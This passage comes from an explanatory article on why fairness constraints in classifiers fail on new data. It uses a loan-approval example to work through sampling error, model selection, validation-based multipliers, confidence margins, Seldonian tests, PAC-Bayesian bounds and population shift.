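The measured gap is typically off by about 4 points, and by about 8 points or more in one test in twenty. A lender with a 5-point limit would fail this perfectly fair classifier in about one test in five.

Most of the sampling error comes from group B. Doubling group A to 1,600 people lowers the standard error only to 3.8 points, while doubling group B to 400 lowers it to 3.1. Equal opportunity is harder to check because it compares only people who repay. With 480 repayers in group A and 60 in group B, the standard error is 6.8 points at the same approval rates. A test set can be much too small to measure fairness even when it is large enough to measure accuracy. An error rate of 10% measured on all 1,000 people has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

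### How the search for a fair model makes it worse

The measured gap of a classifier fixed in advance is as likely to be too small as too large. When a developer picks a classifier for its small measured gap, that gap is more likely to be too small. Suppose a lender trains 20 models, each with a true gap of 10 points and about a 10% chance of a measured gap below 5 points. If the measurement errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one model appears to meet a 5-point limit. Models measured on the same data have similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but training compares far more than 20 models.

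The guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues prove for new data covers both sampling error and selection. On top of the violation that the training procedure itself may leave, each constraint k can be off by a sum of terms, one for each average that the constraint compares. Leaving out logarithms, the sum is proportional to

Σⱼ |M_kj| nⱼ^(−α)

Here nⱼ is the number of training examples behind average j, and M_kj is that average's entry in the constraint matrix. The exponent α is at most ½ and is smaller for very flexible models. With α = ½, a group needs four times as much data to halve its term. In the loan example, group B's term for demographic parity is twice group A's. For equal opportunity, the term for group B's 60 repayers is 2.8 times the term for group A's 480. Adding people from group A does not reduce group B's term.

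Agarwal and colleagues also loosen each limit slightly during training, so that sampling error doesn't rule out the best fair classifier. This protects accuracy but allows a larger true violation. A lender who cares more about staying within the limit has to tighten it instead.

### Fairness on a hundred different splits

In *Debiasing classifiers* (2020), Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues measured how much fairness varies from one sample to the next. They ran nine experiments, each with its own dataset and fairness definition, and repeated each on 100 splits into training and test data. In every experiment they trained random forests and then tried three corrections: reweighing and two methods that adjust a model's outputs.

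In four of the nine experiments, no correction reached full fairness on the test data. In nearly all of them, the results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the correction made the classifier less fair. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

This is better evidence about noise than about constrained training, because none of the three corrections was a Lagrangian method. Six of the experiments also used fairness definitions that are harder to control because they condition on the classifier's output, such as predictive parity.

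Agrawal and colleagues explain the noise with a theorem about the objective λ × loss + (1 − λ) × unfairness, measured on m examples. As m grows, m times the variance of this measurement approaches a sum of four terms. The term that depends most on group size is

(1 − λ)² Σₛ kₛ²σₛ²/πₛ

where πₛ is group s's share of the population, σₛ² is the variance of the decisions within the group, and kₛ is how fast the unfairness penalty changes with the group's rate. If the objective is just the approval gap, then λ is 0 and kₛ² is 1. With 50% approval in both groups, the formula gives 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 = 1.5625. Dividing by 1,000 people and taking the square root gives 0.0395, the same 4 points as before. The table shows how this grows as group B gets rarer.

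| Group B's share of 1,000 people | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points |
| 5% | 7.3 points |
| 1% | 15.9 points |

The theorem treats the classifier as fixed, so it describes sampling error but not the effect of selecting a classifier. The paper goes beyond the theorem when it uses it to explain why a fairness constraint makes training itself less stable. The paper also predicts that the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/πₛ, but in the formula the variance grows at that rate and the standard deviation grows only as 1/√πₛ. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, the fairness measure did vary more as one group became rarer.

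The same analysis suggests correcting a model only partially. For reweighing, this means using weights between 1 and their full values. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial correction gave a fairer classifier on test data than a full one. A developer would have to choose the strength of the correction using separate data, since picking the best one after seeing the test results is another form of selection.

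### Multipliers trained on a second dataset

In the game between a model player and a multiplier player, the two players can use different data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) splits the training set in half. The model player minimises its objective on one half, and the multiplier player measures violations on the other, called the validation half. If a model meets a constraint on its own half only by luck, it probably violates that constraint on the validation half, which raises the multiplier.

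The validation half affects the model only through the multipliers. There is roughly one multiplier per constraint, so there is much less room to fit chance patterns than with a network's parameters. Developers already use validation data to choose settings such as regularisation strength, and this method chooses the multipliers the same way. Woodworth and colleagues had used a similar idea for equalized odds in 2017, training a complicated model on one dataset and fitting a simple correction to it on another.

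The proof rounds the multipliers to a finite grid. Each point on the grid leads to one model, which depends only on the training half. The list of possible models is therefore finite and doesn't depend on the validation half, so a standard bound for finite lists applies. With m constraints and probability 1 − δ, the true violation differs from the violation on the validation half by less than

R √[(m ln(10S/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)]

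- n is the number of examples in the validation half.
- R is the width of the range of values that one example can contribute to a constraint.
- S is the largest value of the loss or of any surrogate constraint.
- ε is the optimisation tolerance.

The formula doesn't include the model's size, but the bound is very loose for small datasets. For example, one of the lender's four demographic parity constraints limits how far group B's rate can exceed the overall rate. In that constraint, an approved member of group B counts for 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 and an approved member of group A counts for −1, so R is 5. With S also 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 99 points for a validation half of 500 people, 10 points for 50,000 and 2 points for a million.

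The bound also does not imply that the violation on the validation half is small. That also requires that some model meets every constraint by a margin, and that models perform about as well on new data as on the training half. A very flexible model may fail the second condition.

Cotter and colleagues tested simplified versions without guarantees on four datasets, averaging over 100 runs. The one-dataset version used all the training data for both players, so both versions had the same amount of data in total. The table gives results for the proxy-Lagrangian. The violation is how many percentage points the worst constraint is above its limit, and is negative if every constraint is below its limit.

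| Data | Violation in training, one dataset | Violation on test, one dataset | Violation on test, two datasets | Test error, one dataset | Test error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

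With one dataset, the violation grew by 1 to 5 points from training to test. Splitting the training data in two to provide a second dataset removed most of the test violation on three of the four benchmarks, but raised error on those three by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Much of this increase probably comes from training the model on half as much data. On COMPAS, for example, training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while test error rose, so the network overfitted the smaller sample more. The team had deliberately made the networks for Adult and COMPAS larger than necessary so that they would overfit.

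The method failed on a task of matching business records, which had 19 constraints, including a minimum share of true matches found in each of 16 countries. The two-dataset version violated a constraint by 4.0 points on its own validation half, so it did not meet all the constraints even before it was applied to new data.

The method doesn't fully solve the problem with interpolating models either, because raising the multipliers has little effect on training losses that are already close to zero.

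### A margin that sets the chance of success

On three of the datasets, the average test violation was close to zero, which still means that many individual models break their limits. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that if a constraint binds and training enforces it exactly, the chance that it holds in the population approaches one half as the data grows. Training puts the measured gap at the limit, so the true gap is equally likely to be above or below it. More data makes the violations smaller but not less common.

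The remedy is to leave a margin that depends on the standard error:

measured violation + zσ/√n ≤ 0

Here σ/√n is the standard error of the measured violation, and z comes from the normal distribution and depends on how sure the lender wants to be (1.645 for 95% confidence). Suppose the lender wants group A's true approval rate to be at most 5 points above group B's, and both rates are near 50%. The table gives the largest gap the lender can allow in the training data.

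| Chance that the limit holds | 1,000 applicants | 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 75% | 2.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 90% | −0.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 95% | −1.5 points | 2.9 points |

With 1,000 applicants, the lender can be 95% sure that group B is no more than 5 points behind in the population only if group B is at least 1.5 points ahead in the training data. If the lender also wants to keep group B from getting more than 5 points ahead, no classifier has enough margin on both sides. A regulator who checks the classifier on another 1,000 people adds a second sampling error of the same size. To pass that check 95% of the time, the lender would need a margin of 9.2 points instead of 6.5.

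The standard error differs from model to model, and adding it to a convex constraint can make the constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues avoid this by requiring the constraint to hold under every reweighting of the training data within a chi-squared distance of z²/n from equal weights. In large samples, this is equivalent to adding the margin. Hashimoto and colleagues used the same distance measure to protect unrecorded groups, with a radius of 16 in the earlier example. Here the radius, z²/n, is 0.0027 for 1,000 applicants at 95% confidence, because the reweightings only have to cover chance differences between samples. Training alternates between minimising the Lagrangian under the worst such reweighting and updating the multiplier.

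A lender with several constraints needs larger margins. If four independent constraints each hold 95% of the time, all four hold together only 81% of the time. With twenty constraints, this falls to 36%. For all four to hold together 95% of the time, each has to hold 98.7% of the time. Fairness constraints are usually correlated, so the method estimates the correlations from the data. To avoid wasting accuracy, it first trains without margins to find out which constraints bind, then tightens only those.

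The team tested the method on the Adult data with logistic regression, 100 times for each of several demographic parity limits between 1 and 5 points. Without a margin, the limit held on test data about half the time. With margins meant to make it hold 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time, the observed frequencies matched these targets. Going from 50% to 95% raised the error rate by 2%. This appears to be a relative increase, which would be about 0.3 percentage points because the error rates were all around 16%.

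This is a small drawback, but the margins are narrow because Adult has 48,842 people. The proof also assumes that the functions are smooth and that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grows without limit. Selection then becomes negligible next to sampling error. A large network trained on a small dataset doesn't meet these assumptions, and the experiment didn't include one. A developer could try adding this margin to the constraints on a second dataset, which would address both selection and sampling error.

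### Algorithms that may return no solution

Seldonian algorithms go further and refuse to return a model that hasn't passed a test. They work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on one part, by any method.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

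If the confidence level is 95%, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. The candidate can be a large network, and selecting it can't bias the safety test, because its training never uses the data for that test.

However, the algorithm may often return nothing. Suppose the lender keeps 400 people from group A and 100 from group B for the safety test. The standard error of the gap is then 5.6 points, and the bound lies 9.2 points above the measured gap. With a limit of 5 points, the candidate passes only if group B is at least 4.2 points ahead in the test. A perfectly fair candidate would pass less than a quarter of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, the lender would need about 5,400 people in the safety test alone.

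These figures use a normal approximation, which can be wrong in small samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any sample size, but for the same 500 people that bound is 20 points above the measured gap.

The guarantee also depends on using the safety data only once. A lender who gets no solution will be tempted to adjust the candidate and test it again on the same data. If ten unfair candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. An algorithm that never returned a solution would also satisfy the guarantee, so a developer comparing algorithms needs to know how often each returns a solution and how often those solutions are fair.

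### PAC-Bayesian bounds

Holding out test data leaves less for training. A PAC-Bayesian bound uses all the data for both training and evaluation, and adds a term to account for selecting the classifier on the same data. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, called the prior π. Training produces another distribution, called the posterior ρ, and the system draws a classifier from ρ for each decision. The added term grows with the KL divergence between ρ and π, so the bound loosens as training moves the distribution further from the prior.

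Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, extend an earlier bound of this type to several fairness definitions. With probability 1 − δ, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus one term for each group:

√[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_a/δ)) / (2m_a)] + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√m_b/δ)) / (2m_b)]

Here m_a and m_b are the numbers of training examples in the two groups. For the lender's 800 and 200 applicants and δ = 0.05, the two terms add up to 20 points even if training changed nothing and the KL divergence is 0. A divergence of 5 raises the total to 26 points, and the extra 6 points account for selection.

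The paper's own bound is tighter. It uses an upper and a lower bound on each group's rate, calculated with a formula that is more precise when rates are near 0% or 100%. The largest possible gap is one group's upper bound minus the other's lower bound. The training algorithm minimises a weighted sum of this fairness bound and a similar bound on the error, so each model comes with its own guarantee.

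They also derive a bound for deterministic classifiers that take a weighted vote among many simple rules. This bound needs its own derivation because choosing a model at random can be fair even when the individual models are not, as in the loan example. The table shows results for the deterministic version, with demographic parity between men and women as the constraint. The last column is the error from giving everyone the more common label.

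| Data | Gap on test data | Guaranteed gap | Test error | Error of a constant decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.8 points | 5.3 points | 20.3% | 24% |
| COMPAS | 14.9 points | 24.2 points | 36.3% | 47% |
| German credit | 2.9 points | 9.9 points | 29.4% | 30% |
| Medical expenditure | 4.5 points | 39.8 points | 15.1% | 18% |

The guarantee for Adult is close enough to the measured gap to be useful, but the guarantee for medical expenditure is nearly nine times the measured gap. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the final optimisation steps when there are many features.

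Accuracy is a more serious problem. The German credit model barely improves on approving everyone, which would explain its small gap. The versions that draw a model at random had smaller gaps on Adult and COMPAS, at 0.9 and 2.3 points, but their error rates were 42.6% and 49.4%, worse than giving everyone the same decision. The team selected settings by the fairness bound alone, which favours models like these. A lender would also need to set a maximum error. The experiments cover only votes among one-feature rules, with two groups, so they don't show whether useful bounds are possible for neural networks.

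### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data. In the original loan example, the features don't reveal the group, and the approval gap is 0.3(p − q), where p and q are the shares of repayers and defaulters the lender approves. The factor 0.3 is the difference between the groups' repayment rates, 60% and 30%. A classifier with p − q = 0.2 therefore has a gap of 6 points. If the lender moves to a region where only 10% of group B would repay, the difference in repayment rates rises to 0.5 and the same classifier has a gap of 10 points. It still satisfies equalized odds, because p and q are the same for both groups. The same change in population can thus violate one constraint and not another, depending on what each measures and what has changed.

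*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the COMPAS reoffending data. A classifier trained with an existing method had a fairness gap of at most 2 points on the original data. Reweighting the examples raised the gap to at least 20 points. The distribution of each feature stayed almost the same, so a developer comparing the old and new data one feature at a time would have noticed almost nothing.

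One remedy is to train the classifier to be fair under every reweighting of the training data. Training is again a game with multipliers, played between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent solves a set of linear programs to find the reweighting with the largest gap between groups, and puts the whole multiplier budget on the fairness constraint for that reweighting. The learner responds by solving a cost-sensitive classification problem. An outer loop also reweights the examples to maximize the classifier's loss.

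Taken literally, the requirement that a classifier be fair under every reweighting is too strict. The only deterministic classifiers that meet it are those that approve everyone or nobody. If a deterministic classifier approves anyone in group A and rejects anyone in group B, the opponent can put all of each group's weight on those two people and get a gap of 100 points. The experiments ran the inner game for only five or ten rounds and capped the multipliers at 1, so they probably enforced the constraint only weakly.

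The tests used milder changes, in which each person's weight could rise or fall by up to a fraction ε while each group's total weight stayed the same. On most of the four datasets, the method's fairness gap grew more slowly with ε than it did with Agarwal and colleagues' method, reweighing or adjusting the outputs. On unweighted test data, accuracy fell by at most 5% to 10%, and the method was hardly any fairer than the others except on COMPAS, where the difference was up to 12%. The method therefore helps against a changed population but does little about sampling error or selection.

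A classifier can also seem more robust on this test just because it gives nearly everyone the same decision. For a deterministic classifier, the reweighting can move a group's approval rate p by at most ε times the smaller of p and 1 − p. With ε = 0.2, a classifier that approves 50% of both groups can end up with a gap of 20 points, while one that approves 10% of both can end up with a gap of at most 4. Mandal and colleagues would need to compare classifiers with similar approval rates to rule out this effect.

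Reweighting also covers only people who resemble someone in the training data. A lender who expands to another US state may meet applicants with new kinds of jobs, or find that the same income predicts repayment less well. The census benchmark of Kliachkin and colleagues doesn't test for such changes, because each experiment used a single state's records. Delzer and Bender's tissue images come closer to representing a change of hospital, because the misleading feature was a hospital's colour cast, but the groups were types of image rather than types of patient.

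No training method can guarantee a limit on the approval gap in every possible population. If a classifier approves some people and rejects others, there could be a population in which it approves everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B. A guarantee requires assuming a limit on how much the population can change, which the training data can't confirm.

After the model is in use, the lender can keep measuring the gap in approval rates as soon as it makes its decisions. It can't measure the equal opportunity gap directly, because that also requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, and the lender never finds that out.
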